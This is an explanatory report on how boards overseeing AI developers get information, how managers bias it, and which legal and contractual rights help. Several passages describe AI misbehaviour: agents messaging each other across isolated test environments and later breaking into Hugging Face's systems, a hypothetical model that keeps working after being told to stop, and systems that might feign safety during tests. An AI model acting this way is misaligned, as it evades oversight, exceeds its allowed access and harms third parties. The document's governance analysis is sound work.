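# How boards that oversee AI developers get information, and how that information is biased

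## The boards that oversee AI developers and why they depend on others for facts

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, usually have at least one body that oversees their leaders. It may be a board of directors, a safety committee, an ethics board or an oversight body outside the company. This report uses "board" to mean any group that oversees or advises an AI developer.

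Board members rarely test a model (a trained AI system) themselves, and they are rarely present when something goes wrong. They learn about test results and incidents from other people, most of whom work for the developer and many of whom have a stake in how the information is presented. A board with the legal power to stop a dangerous release can still allow it because nobody told its members about the danger.

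### Four kinds of board

A board of directors legally governs a company and can appoint and dismiss its chief executive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The directors approve any change to this framework, but they usually learn of decisions about particular models after managers have made them. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, approve the report and make the decisions that follow from it. They then send the report, their decisions and feedback from colleagues to the directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The directors and the trust must give their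 own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks that other developers already create.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit oversees the company that sells ChatGPT, and the nonprofit's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Fortune (2025) described the SSC as a four-person panel, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, with authority to halt the release of systems it finds unsafe.

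An ethics board decides or advises on ethical and safety questions, from inside the company or under a contract with it. Google DeepMind has an internal one, the Responsibility and Safety Council. According to the company's *Responsibility & Safety* page, the council checks research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Its co-chairs are the chief operating officer and a vice-president, so some of the reviewers also help run the company. A separate Launch Review forum clears models for launch, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). It is less clear what information reaches the directors of Alphabet, the parent company. Some of them sit with senior managers on a council that discusses the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. But the governance section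 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocol for severe risks, mentions only reviews "with escalation procedures" and names no board that must receive the results.

Meta's Oversight Board is separate from the company. It rules on whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts, and Meta must carry out the rulings. Its cases can involve AI-generated content. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes a 2026 case in which it overturned Meta's decision about a reported AI-generated sexualised video. Its remit does not cover the training or release of Meta's own models. Meta pays for the board, and Reuters (2026) reported in May that the company had committed further money to keep it running through 2028.

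What a board can find out depends heavily on whether it sits inside or outside the company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compares the two. Members of an internal board get information more easily because they already know people around the company and understand how it works. But they are employees of a company that can disband their board, and they will find it harder to talk openly about risks when the remedy would cost money. Members of an external board are more independent but need longer to learn what is going on.

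### What a board needs to know

People who can halt a release need the safety test results, and they need to hear about the release while they can still object. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for its policing technology until 2022. That year the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned, as Schuett and colleagues recount.

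A board that oversees safety over the longer run also needs to hear about incidents and near misses, because these show whether the safeguards work outside a test. It also needs to know how the company uses models that it has not released. Google DeepMind classes some internal uses as high-risk, such as using a model to automate AI research or to build the company's own security systems. Outsiders who have never seen a model are unlikely to warn of problems with it. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than any model it has already analysed in public. The company makes that determination itself, so no analysis is due if staff underestimate the model's risks.

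Boards also need to know about breaches of the company's own safety rules, because those rules are often the only detailed standard a board can hold managers to. Anthropic has committed to updating its directors every quarter on staff reports of possible breaches, whether or not an investigation has confirmed them.

To judge a decision about a post, the Oversight Board's members must know which rules and procedures Meta applied and whether the account's owner got special treatment.

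### Why managers know more than the board

Managers know more about the company than the board does, a gap called information asymmetry. Much of it arises because board members work so few hours. Schuett and colleagues found no external ethics board that seemed to require full-time work, and Axon's had only two official meetings a year. They list one or two hours a week as one option for members. Two hours a week is about 104 hours a year, or less than three weeks of full-time work. Schuett (2022) points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that non-executive directors, who hold no management job in the company, also work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them.

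The material is also hard to judge. If managers report that a new model is not dangerously good at hacking, a careful reader would want to know how hard the testers tried to draw the skill out, what tools they gave the model, and whether it behaved differently because it could tell it was being tested. Schuett and colleagues warned in 2023 that systems might learn to pretend to be safe during tests. A director with a background in law or finance may not know to ask about any of this. When OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an independent committee, it named a machine-learning professor, a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony as members. This mix is sensible for many purposes, but it leaves much of the technical reading to one person.

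Managers also usually control the agenda, deciding what goes into the papers for a meeting and when members get them. OpenAI says its leadership briefs the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases. Schuett repeats a warning from earlier research on risk management that people doing the checking may not realise they see only what the people they check choose to show them.

The Oversight Board ran into this problem in 2021 with Facebook (now Meta). The company had referred the case of former US president Donald Trump to the board, along with a question about how to enforce rules against political leaders' accounts. It did not mention cross-check, its system for reviewing decisions about high-profile users. The board believed that cross-check covered many of those leaders. It described the omission in a report, which Engadget quoted in *Oversight Board slams Facebook’s lack of transparency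 in VIP moderation*, and concluded when announcing the report that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming".

Yet the company answered most of the board's questions. From January to June 2021 the board asked Facebook 156 questions, and Screen Rant reported that the company declined to answer or only partly answered 26 of them (one in six). The count is a poor guide to how much information the board lacked, because it leaves out questions that members didn't think to ask, such as those about systems they didn't suspect existed.

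### Where the facts come from and how they go wrong

Schuett and colleagues write that an internal ethics board has access to some information by default, while an external board relies on public information and whatever the company decides to share. Either kind of board can gather more itself through formal requests for documents or informal coffee chats with employees.

Taking information from the company is convenient, but the authors warn that the company might distort it, "intentionally or not". It might withhold some facts, overemphasise or misrepresent others, deliver information late, or bury it in long documents.

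Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests on a new model, and the model fails two. Managers could leave the two failures out of their report, which is withholding. They could mention the failures in one line and spend four pages on the eight passes, which is overemphasis. Calling the failures "inconclusive" when they were clear would be misrepresentation. Managers could also write a complete and accurate report but send it the day after launch, or send it in good time with the failures on page 180 of an appendix. In either case, the board would still make its decision without knowing about the two failures.

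To get around this, Schuett and colleagues suggest that members build good relationships with a few trusted employees. They concede that this takes more time and that some first-hand information, such as the records of directors' past meetings, may stay out of reach.

They also expect different sources to be biased in different directions. Management reports might be too positive, while whistleblower reports, in which insiders bypass the normal reporting line to report suspected wrongdoing or danger, might be too negative. They think the most objective information will probably come from outside assessors and from internal audit, a company unit that tests the company's controls and reports to the board. Since no source is best for everything, they advise boards to combine several and cross-check important information.

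All this is plausible, but it is an argument from incentives. Schuett and colleagues say "might" and did not measure either bias, so the size of each remains open. The claim about whistleblowers could mean that individual reports exaggerate, or that each report is accurate but together they give too bleak a picture, because whistleblowers don't report tests that went well. A board would be right to discount an exaggerated report, but discounting an accurate one because of its source would be a serious mistake. These biases are therefore better treated as hypotheses to test for each source.

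The table below lists the expected biases with rough rankings of cost and speed. Nobody seems to have measured any of the three. The weaknesses in the last two rows come from Schuett's 2022 paper. He notes a complaint from other industries that internal auditors step in too late and side with the managers they should be monitoring. He adds that outside auditors may lack context, may not get sensitive material, and typically see the company at a single moment.

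| Source | Likely bias | Cost to the board | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management reports | Too positive | Low, since managers do the writing | Fast, but on the managers' timetable |
| Document requests | Depends on who picks the documents | Moderate, since someone has to read them | Moderate, slow if managers resist |
| Conversations with staff | Varies with the person | High in members' time | Slow to set up, fast once trust exists |
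| Whistleblower reports | Possibly too negative | Low to receive, high to investigate | Unpredictable |
| Internal audit | Small, unless auditors grow close to managers | Moderate, with a permanent team to fund | Slow, sometimes too late |
| Outside assessors | Small, but gaps in context and access | High | Slow, and a snapshot when it comes |

### Four causes of a false picture

When a board finds that its understanding was wrong or incomplete, it has to find out why, because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. The phrase "intentionally or not" covers at least four possible causes.

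Somebody may have lied to the board. To find out, members need records that this person did not write and cannot change, such as the raw logs of a test.

Selective reporting is harder to prove, since every sentence can be true. In the invented case above, a board that asks whether the report of eight passes is accurate will get an honest yes. It would do better to ask for a list of every test that anyone ran. Facebook did the same with cross-check, whether deliberately or by accident, when it asked a real question and left out a fact relevant to the answer.

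Honest optimism is a different problem, because the managers believe what they tell the board. Schuett lists cognitive biases among the reasons risk management fails, and gives the example of availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily instances come to mind. A team that has launched five models without an accident has none to remember, and may sincerely underestimate the danger of the sixth. A second judgement from somebody with no stake in the launch would help the board catch this error. Questioning the team about its honesty or reading its internal emails would only confirm that it meant what it told the board.

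The developer may also not know the facts itself. The watchdog group Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of OpenAI's recent restructuring, describes such a case. In May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, were leaving one another messages from test environments that should have kept them apart, but staff did not understand what this meant. In July agents from those tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. During that week even candid managers could not have told the SSC who the attacker was, and comparing their accounts would not have helped, because none of them knew.

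## Securing a right to information in advance

A legal right to information helps a board only when somebody in the company has the facts and the board does not. It would not have helped the SSC learn who attacked Hugging Face during the week when OpenAI itself did not know. The strength of the right depends on the kind of board. Directors can rely on a statute, while a committee, or an observer who attends meetings without a vote, has only the rights granted in the documents that set up the role. An external board has only its contract with the company. Members do best to settle these terms before there is bad news, because managers will find it easier to agree to a general rule than to hand over a particular embarrassing file.

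### What directors can inspect

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI's nonprofit is one too. Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law allows any director to examine the company's books and records "for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position as a director". If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, which can order the company to open its records and allow copies. The company has to prove that the director's purpose is improper. A director who wants the raw logs of a failed safety test should have little trouble on this point, since overseeing risk is part of a director's job.

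Stockholders have a much harder time getting records. To see anything beyond stockholder lists, they must themselves prove a proper purpose, and the court can normally order only the records on a fixed list. To get other records, they must show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential. Delaware narrowed stockholders' rights in March 2025, according to Perkins Coie's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025). The tighter limits do not apply to directors.

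Even a board member whom the law treats as an equal can get information late and buried in a large volume of documents. *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (Laster, 2013), a leading case on directors' rights, describes how a hotel company's directors hid a deal from a colleague, Jason Kalisman. The company's lawyer told him that no transaction was under consideration. Days later, on March 29, 2013, Kalisman learned that the board would meet the next day to approve one. He received about 460 pages by email that day, which would take nearly eight hours to read at a minute a page, and the first meeting began at two the following afternoon.

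Laster repeated earlier rulings that a director's right to information is "essentially unfettered in nature" and that a company cannot choose which directors learn what. The right extends to confidential legal advice, because the directors are joint clients of the company's lawyers. But there are three limits on access to that advice:

- The director may have agreed to a narrower right beforehand.
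- The board may openly appoint a committee that hires its own lawyers and keeps their advice to itself.
- The director and the company may have become opponents, so that the director can no longer expect to share its lawyers.

Kalisman lost access to new advice about the deal from the day of the meetings, but he kept his right to the earlier advice because his colleagues had misled him. The company's fear that he would misuse the information did not defeat his claim, though Laster thought concrete evidence of misuse might have. Anyone joining an AI developer's board should read an access or confidentiality agreement closely before signing, because it could narrow their right to information for as long as they serve.

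Managers cannot limit a director's access to information on their own. *In re WeWork Litigation* (2020) involved two directors who were suing SoftBank, a major investor in the office-rental company WeWork, on WeWork's behalf. A new committee decided that the two had no authority to sue. The directors sought the managers' exchanges with the company's lawyers to learn how far the managers had influenced the committee's creation, and the managers refused. Chancellor Bouchard ordered them to hand over the exchanges because the board, not management, has ultimate authority over the company. The ruling could matter after an AI incident if lawyers run the internal investigation. Managers who tell a director that the findings are legally privileged (confidential between lawyer and client) would need the board's backing to withhold them.

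The right can also extend well beyond formal papers. In a 2019 case brought by the founder of the pizza company Papa John's, who was still a director, the court ordered the production of directors' texts and messages from their personal email accounts, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild.

These rights are strong, but enforcing them in court can take months. Although Laster ruled two days after Kalisman filed his motion, the WeWork directors were first refused in May 2020 and got their order in late August. A developer could launch a model in that time. Directors may also lose the right when they leave the board. The law firm Katten reports a case in which the court refused inspection to a man who was allegedly a former director and owned no stock. It therefore matters who can remove a director. At OpenAI's for-profit company, the nonprofit can remove directors, as can a two-thirds vote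 of shareholders, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months.

The largest weakness of section 220(d) is that it gives directors a right to inspect records but does not oblige managers to tell them when there is something worth inspecting. Kalisman suspected a deal and asked about it, but a director who has never heard of a test has no reason to request its logs.

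### What OpenAI promised its safety committee

Section 220(d) covers the records of the company on whose board the director sits. At OpenAI, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, but a separate for-profit company develops the models. As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, also sat on the for-profit company's board. The other SSC members could therefore inspect that company's records as its directors, while Kolter has to rely on what OpenAI has promised.

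OpenAI made those promises in October 2025, when it wanted to restructure and needed the state officials who supervise charities not to object. It set them out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Paragraph 9 gives the SSC oversight of safety and security practices in the development and release of models, and requires a contract between the two companies to give it an "effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions in this area. Paragraph 11 allows the SSC to require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

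OpenAI has not published the documents that contain the details. Paragraph 9 refers readers to a September 2024 decision by the nonprofit's board for a full description of the SSC's authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI also has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". If the term covers only public releases, the SSC may have no approval right over an internal test that goes wrong.

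Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair may attend all board and committee meetings of the for-profit company (the PBC) as an observer. The chair also receives "all information regularly shared with the PBC Board" and any additional information on AI safety and security that the PBC's directors get. OpenAI agreed to almost the same terms with Delaware, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

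Suppose engineers write a memo about a model that got out of its test environment. If managers send the memo to the for-profit company's directors, Kolter must get it too. If they present it at a board meeting, he can sit in and listen. But if the memo goes no further than the chief executive, paragraph 10 gives Kolter no right to see it. The chief executive, Sam Altman, is also a director, but a memo sent to him as chief executive would hardly count as information shared with the board. Kolter's right therefore depends on how much managers tell the directors, and it does not stop managers from withholding a danger from both the directors and the SSC's chair.

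One-off papers leave a smaller gap. Kolter receives everything that the directors get regularly, on any subject, but he receives other papers only if they concern safety or security. He might therefore not see a one-off paper about a large customer contract that depends on a launch date, even though it would help him understand why managers were in a hurry.

Paragraph 13 goes further in one respect, because it does not depend on what the for-profit company's directors have seen. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the services and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, which can include access to advanced research, AI models and employees. If the two sides cannot agree on what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

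This term is powerful on paper. Suppose the SSC wants two engineers to read raw test logs for it, and managers offer a quarterly briefing instead. The nonprofit's board could rule that the SSC needs the engineers, and the for-profit company would have to supply them. But nearly everyone making that ruling would also be a director of the for-profit company. They owe separate duties to the nonprofit when they act for it, and OpenAI must train them in those duties every year. Even so, they would need some determination to overrule managers whose refusal they might already have accepted as directors of the company.

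The agreement partly addresses this overlap. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter was to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026, a month before the deadline, that OpenAI had not yet named one. Two directors had joined in July, but each sat on both boards and ran a company that was an OpenAI customer.

The California Attorney General secured clearer information rights for his office. The nonprofit must give the office 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a change of control of the for-profit company. The notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. The office can request further information, which it must get promptly, and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The published paragraphs on the SSC contain no such notice period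 and no penalty for omitting facts. The contract may contain both, but outsiders cannot check because it is unpublished.

### Who does the committee's reading

A right to information does little good if nobody has time to use it. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain said it was unrealistic to expect part-time directors alone to oversee a company with thousands of employees, and asked that the SSC have full-time staff and consulting experts. By September 2026 the group had found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the for-profit company. The nonprofit had hired people for grants and general operations, but it had no chief executive.

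The group also cites testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. A lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the for-profit company "ensures safety". His testimony is limited evidence because the question was about research staff, and a committee can oversee safety without doing research. "No public evidence" also does not rule out that employees of the for-profit company work for the SSC under the unpublished services agreement. Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no pushback.

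However, borrowed employees would solve only part of the problem. An engineer who helps the SSC for three months and then returns to a manager in the for-profit company has an incentive to criticize that manager's work less harshly. Staff whom the SSC hires and fires itself would lack that incentive, though they would take longer to learn where to look. The critics have asked OpenAI to publish figures for the SSC's funding, personnel and access to technology, which would resolve much of the dispute.

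### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors. According to Anthropic, it also advises the board and the company's leaders, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees are not directors, so section 220(d) as written does not cover them. They receive risk reports and release decisions under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the directors can change.

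The trust's best protection is indirect, through the board. The trust elects most of the directors, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), and those directors can inspect anything section 220(d) allows. If the risk reports stopped, trustees could ask the directors to demand them, or choose more inquisitive directors when seats next came up. This works only if the directors share the trustees' concern. It is also slow, so a trustee with doubts about next week's launch would have to persuade a director to act at once.

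Others at Anthropic also have a good deal of power. Popular AI reports from the same October 2026 filing that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thought that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, better information rights would help the trustees less than they would help a panel of engineers, who would be more likely to notice what is missing from a risk report.

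### Boards that have only a contract

An external board and the company are separate legal entities, so the board has only the rights the two have agreed on. Schuett and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a contract can bind the company in a way that an internal ethics board cannot. They add that the board still cannot force the company to act. The worst legal consequence the company faces is liability for breaking the contract. The board's members can also make their objections public or resign.

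Meta's Oversight Board is the most elaborate example. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees. The trust funds and manages a company that contracts with the board's members. Meta pays the trust several years in advance, which makes it harder to punish an awkward question by cutting the budget. The board's charter lets it request information that it reasonably needs to decide a case, but as the cross-check affair showed, this covers only what members think to request.

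DeepMind's health division, which worked with British hospitals, had a panel of independent reviewers from 2016. The panel ended after DeepMind announced in 2018 that the division would move to Google. A reorganisation like this could end any right that depends on one company's promise. OpenAI's critics worry that a stock-market listing could do the same, and Not For Private Gain calls for the company to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive one.

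Axon paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting attended, plus travel. An outside organisation, the Policing Project, supplied staff, did research and drafted reports. That is more support than the SSC is publicly known to have. The board also published two annual reports. Axon still did not consult the board before announcing Taser drones for schools, and the announcement led most members to resign.

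Resigning attracts attention, but board members who leave lose whatever access they had, and the company can choose what replaces them. Axon set up a new council later in 2022, which comments on only some of the company's products, with a focus on racial equity and ethics. A right to be consulted before each product announcement, with a penalty for ignoring it, would have given the original members leverage short of resigning.

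### Terms to negotiate

Few boards will get every term listed below. They should first seek a duty to volunteer bad news and a remedy for refusal, because the other terms help only when members know what to ask for and managers have a reason to answer.

- Scope: name the records that the board can see. They should include all test results, incident and near-miss logs, internal uses of unreleased models, and the reasons for each release decision. Define "safety and security" in the contract itself. Give the right to every member, so that it does not depend on one chair's diligence.

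- Deadlines: set a minimum time between complete papers and a decision. Suppose the period is 21 days and managers plan to launch on June 30. They must deliver the papers by June 9. If they leave out one set of test results until June 16, the 21 days start again from then and the earliest launch date becomes July 7. This gives managers a reason to send everything the first time. A page limit on the summary, with the failures at the front, makes burying harder.

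- Direct access to staff: members should be able to speak to any employee without a manager's permission or presence. The company should tell employees in writing that they may speak freely. The board also needs some staff of its own, whose pay and promotion it decides.

- A budget for experts: the board should control the money and choose whom to hire. Several years' funding in advance is better than an annual grant, which managers could cut after a difficult year.

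- A duty to volunteer bad news: tie the duty to events that staff can recognise without judging how serious they are. OpenAI's staff did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages in May 2026, so a duty to report "significant risks" might have produced nothing. A better clause would require a report within 72 hours whenever a model communicates or acts outside its test environment, or whenever staff switch off a safety monitor. The board will get some false alarms, and it should say in advance that it will not hold them against anyone.

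- A remedy for refusal: managers who withhold a record should have to give their reasons in writing within a few days. Someone who does not work for them should then settle the dispute, and the release should wait in the meantime. An external board should also have the right to publish the fact that the company refused, even if the record itself must stay secret.

- Survival: the terms should continue through a merger, a restructuring or a stock-market listing, and the company should need the board's consent to change them. Members who leave should keep the right to tell their successors which requests are still unanswered.

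## Reading reports from management

Even a board with strong information rights will get most of its information from reports written by managers. Schuett and colleagues expect those reports to make things look better than they are. Evidence from OpenAI and three companies in other industries mostly supports this view.

### How bad news drops out of a report

A report on a new model starts as a large set of test results and may reach the directors as a page or two. In the earlier example, a hypothetical model passed eight safety tests and failed two.

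The test team had planned twelve tests but had time for only ten. The model turned out to be too good at hacking, and it sometimes kept working after a tester told it to stop. The team wrote up the ten results but did not mention the two tests it hadn't run, because they had no results to report.

The team's manager suspects that a fault in the setup caused the hacking result and asks for a second run, which the model passes. The manager reports the second run and moves the first to a footnote. This may be reasonable, but nobody reran the eight tests that the model had passed, and a faulty setup can also produce a false pass.

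The head of safety combines this report with others on privacy and misuse, and describes the remaining failure as "one area where work continues". A lawyer who worries that the paper could come out in a lawsuit suggests changing that phrase to "mitigations are under way". The chief executive's staff then cut the paper from twenty pages to one and write that the model met the company's standards in nearly all tests. At the board meeting, the chief executive has ten minutes for the subject and spends most of them on the launch plan.

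Everyone involved could defend what they did, and nobody lied. Yet the directors do not know that two tests are missing, that the model failed the hacking test the first time, or that it sometimes continues after being told to stop.

Small losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose a piece of bad news has to get past five people, and each of them passes it on 80% of the time. The board will hear it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the company persuades all five to pass it on 90% of the time, the figure rises to 59%. Cutting the chain to two people who each pass it on 80% of the time raises it slightly more, to 64%. This calculation treats each person's decision as independent, which is too simple. People are probably more willing to pass on alarming news, and once one person has softened the wording, the next is less likely to notice the problem. Still, a board that wants to hear more of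 the bad news should consider hearing from the test team directly before it asks everyone in between to be more candid.

Management reports can also be too negative. A head of security who wants a bigger budget has a reason to stress threats. A manager who fears blame may list every conceivable risk, so that directors cannot tell which ones matter.

### What OpenAI's directors say they heard

Helen Toner joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He soon returned, and she left the board. In a 2024 interview she said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

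For example, she said nobody told the board before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. She said he had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not know how well these worked or what needed to change.

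Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, supports the ChatGPT example. She testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she has four children with Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and works for a company he owns. But OpenAI's managers may have judged in good faith that the launch was too small to report. Staff reportedly thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and developers had been able to use its underlying model since March 2022. If so, the problem was that the board had left this judgement to managers, and a rule requiring notice of every public release would have solved it.

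That defence does not work for the Startup Fund, because Altman could have told the directors what he owned without predicting anything. Toner's claim about safety processes matters most to anyone overseeing safety, but it is the hardest to check because she described the inaccurate statements only in general terms.

Toner and her former colleague Tasha McCauley repeated much of this under oath in May 2026, in video testimony for the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Toner said she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things" (Daily Journal). McCauley said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She added that senior staff had raised concerns about Altman, and that the board was hearing about a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. The board received some of this in writing, including a 52-page memo from co-founder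 Ilya Sutskever (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

Both women had voted to dismiss Altman, so they have an interest in showing that they were right. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, did not share that interest. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and was sometimes deceptive with her. Yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive because she feared the company would fall apart, and she pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully. This makes her criticism more credible, although by 2026 she had co-founded her own AI company.

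Altman rejected the attack on his character, saying under cross-examination, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The company can also cite a law firm's 2024 review, which found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

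The verdict does not settle who was right, because the jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). On May 18, it rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation, finding that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing. The judge said that substantial evidence supported that finding, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

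OpenAI's board was probably badly informed in 2022 and 2023, since three former directors said so under oath. It is much less certain that Altman meant to mislead them.

### Two disputes about safety reviews

The trial also brought up two occasions when a model may have bypassed, or nearly bypassed, OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the internal body that reviewed risky releases before launch. The two occasions involved different models and people, though accounts of the period can easily confuse them.

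Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described this in her testimony, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She said the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low. CryptoRank, which repackages other outlets' news, counts the release among the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

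A list of OpenAI's own launches could be complete and accurate and still leave out a launch by a partner such as Microsoft. Directors should therefore ask for a list of every place where people outside the company can use a model, regardless of who released it.

In the other dispute, Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the department. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

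Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That standard is sensible, but his answer is not evidence that the release happened this way. Schizer was giving opinions on facts that Musk's side, which was paying him $1,500 an hour, still had to prove.

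Murati's testimony is about a statement to a fellow executive and does not establish that anyone told the board the same thing. Her response is still a useful model for directors. Management reports often cite someone else's approval, as in "legal has cleared this" or "the safety team is comfortable". A director can phone the person or team named and ask whether that is true.

Toner testified that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to courtroom notes by the journalist Lopatto. If so, a report to the board that a model had passed DSB review would have meant less in the early days than it did later, and the directors could not have known this from the wording alone.

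### Three companies with better records

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's board comes from people's memories of what others told them. Three cases from other industries left more documents. The first two are lawsuits, described here at a stage when no court had decided the facts, so much of what follows about them is allegation.

Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, recalled all its products in April 2015 because of contamination with the bacterium listeria. Eight people fell ill and three of them died. A stockholder obtained the board's minutes and sued the directors. The table compares the test results in his complaint with those minutes, using the descriptions of both in the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019).

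| Date | What managers had, according to the complaint | What the board heard, according to the minutes and complaint |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Two reports of listeria at the Oklahoma plant from an outside laboratory, after five positive tests in 2013 | Nothing about listeria on January 29 |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and three results for coliform bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations, and "a good report" from a state environmental regulator |
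| September 2014 | Part of a run of ten positive listeria tests that year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| February 13–21, 2015 | A notice that Texas health officials had found listeria in samples, and positive swabs at the Texas plant | Nothing about listeria on February 19 |
| February 25, 2015 | A limited recall, which had begun two days earlier | Inspectors were working on the recall, and more information would follow |

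Both favourable items in the table may well have been true, in which case management reported selectively. A director who heard that the audit "went well" could have asked for every other sanitation result since the last meeting.

Strine had to accept the complaint's version at this stage and draw all fair inferences in the stockholder's favour. The minutes may also be incomplete, since somebody could have mentioned listeria without the secretary writing it down. The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, regular government inspections and outside audits, and that managers reported to them on operations. A lower court had dismissed the case on that basis. Strine disagreed, because nothing required managers to tell the board what they learned from these arrangements. The complaint described no board committee on food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no rule about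 what managers had to report.

The ruling matters for directors of other Delaware companies, including Anthropic. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to the board. Courts are lenient towards directors who have tried. Strine cites a case that failed even though the stockholders alleged managers had deliberately kept information from the audit committee. But directors who set up no such system, and rely on managers to mention what matters, may be held personally liable.

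Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The stockholders alleged that managers had seen warning signs that never reached the board, that no board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety, and that the directors had focused too much on rapid production. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that these allegations were strong enough for the case to go ahead and that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. The case then settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reported, and no court found the allegations true.

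The third case, Wells Fargo, has the best record because investigators had access to the company's staff and internal records. To meet sales goals, employees at the bank's retail arm, the Community Bank, had opened accounts that customers had not authorised. The bank's independent directors hired a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. A data firm also had unrestricted access to relevant databases. Managers did not see the results until two days before they were published in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The facts in the report are the investigators' findings, although the directors who published it had their own reputations to protect.

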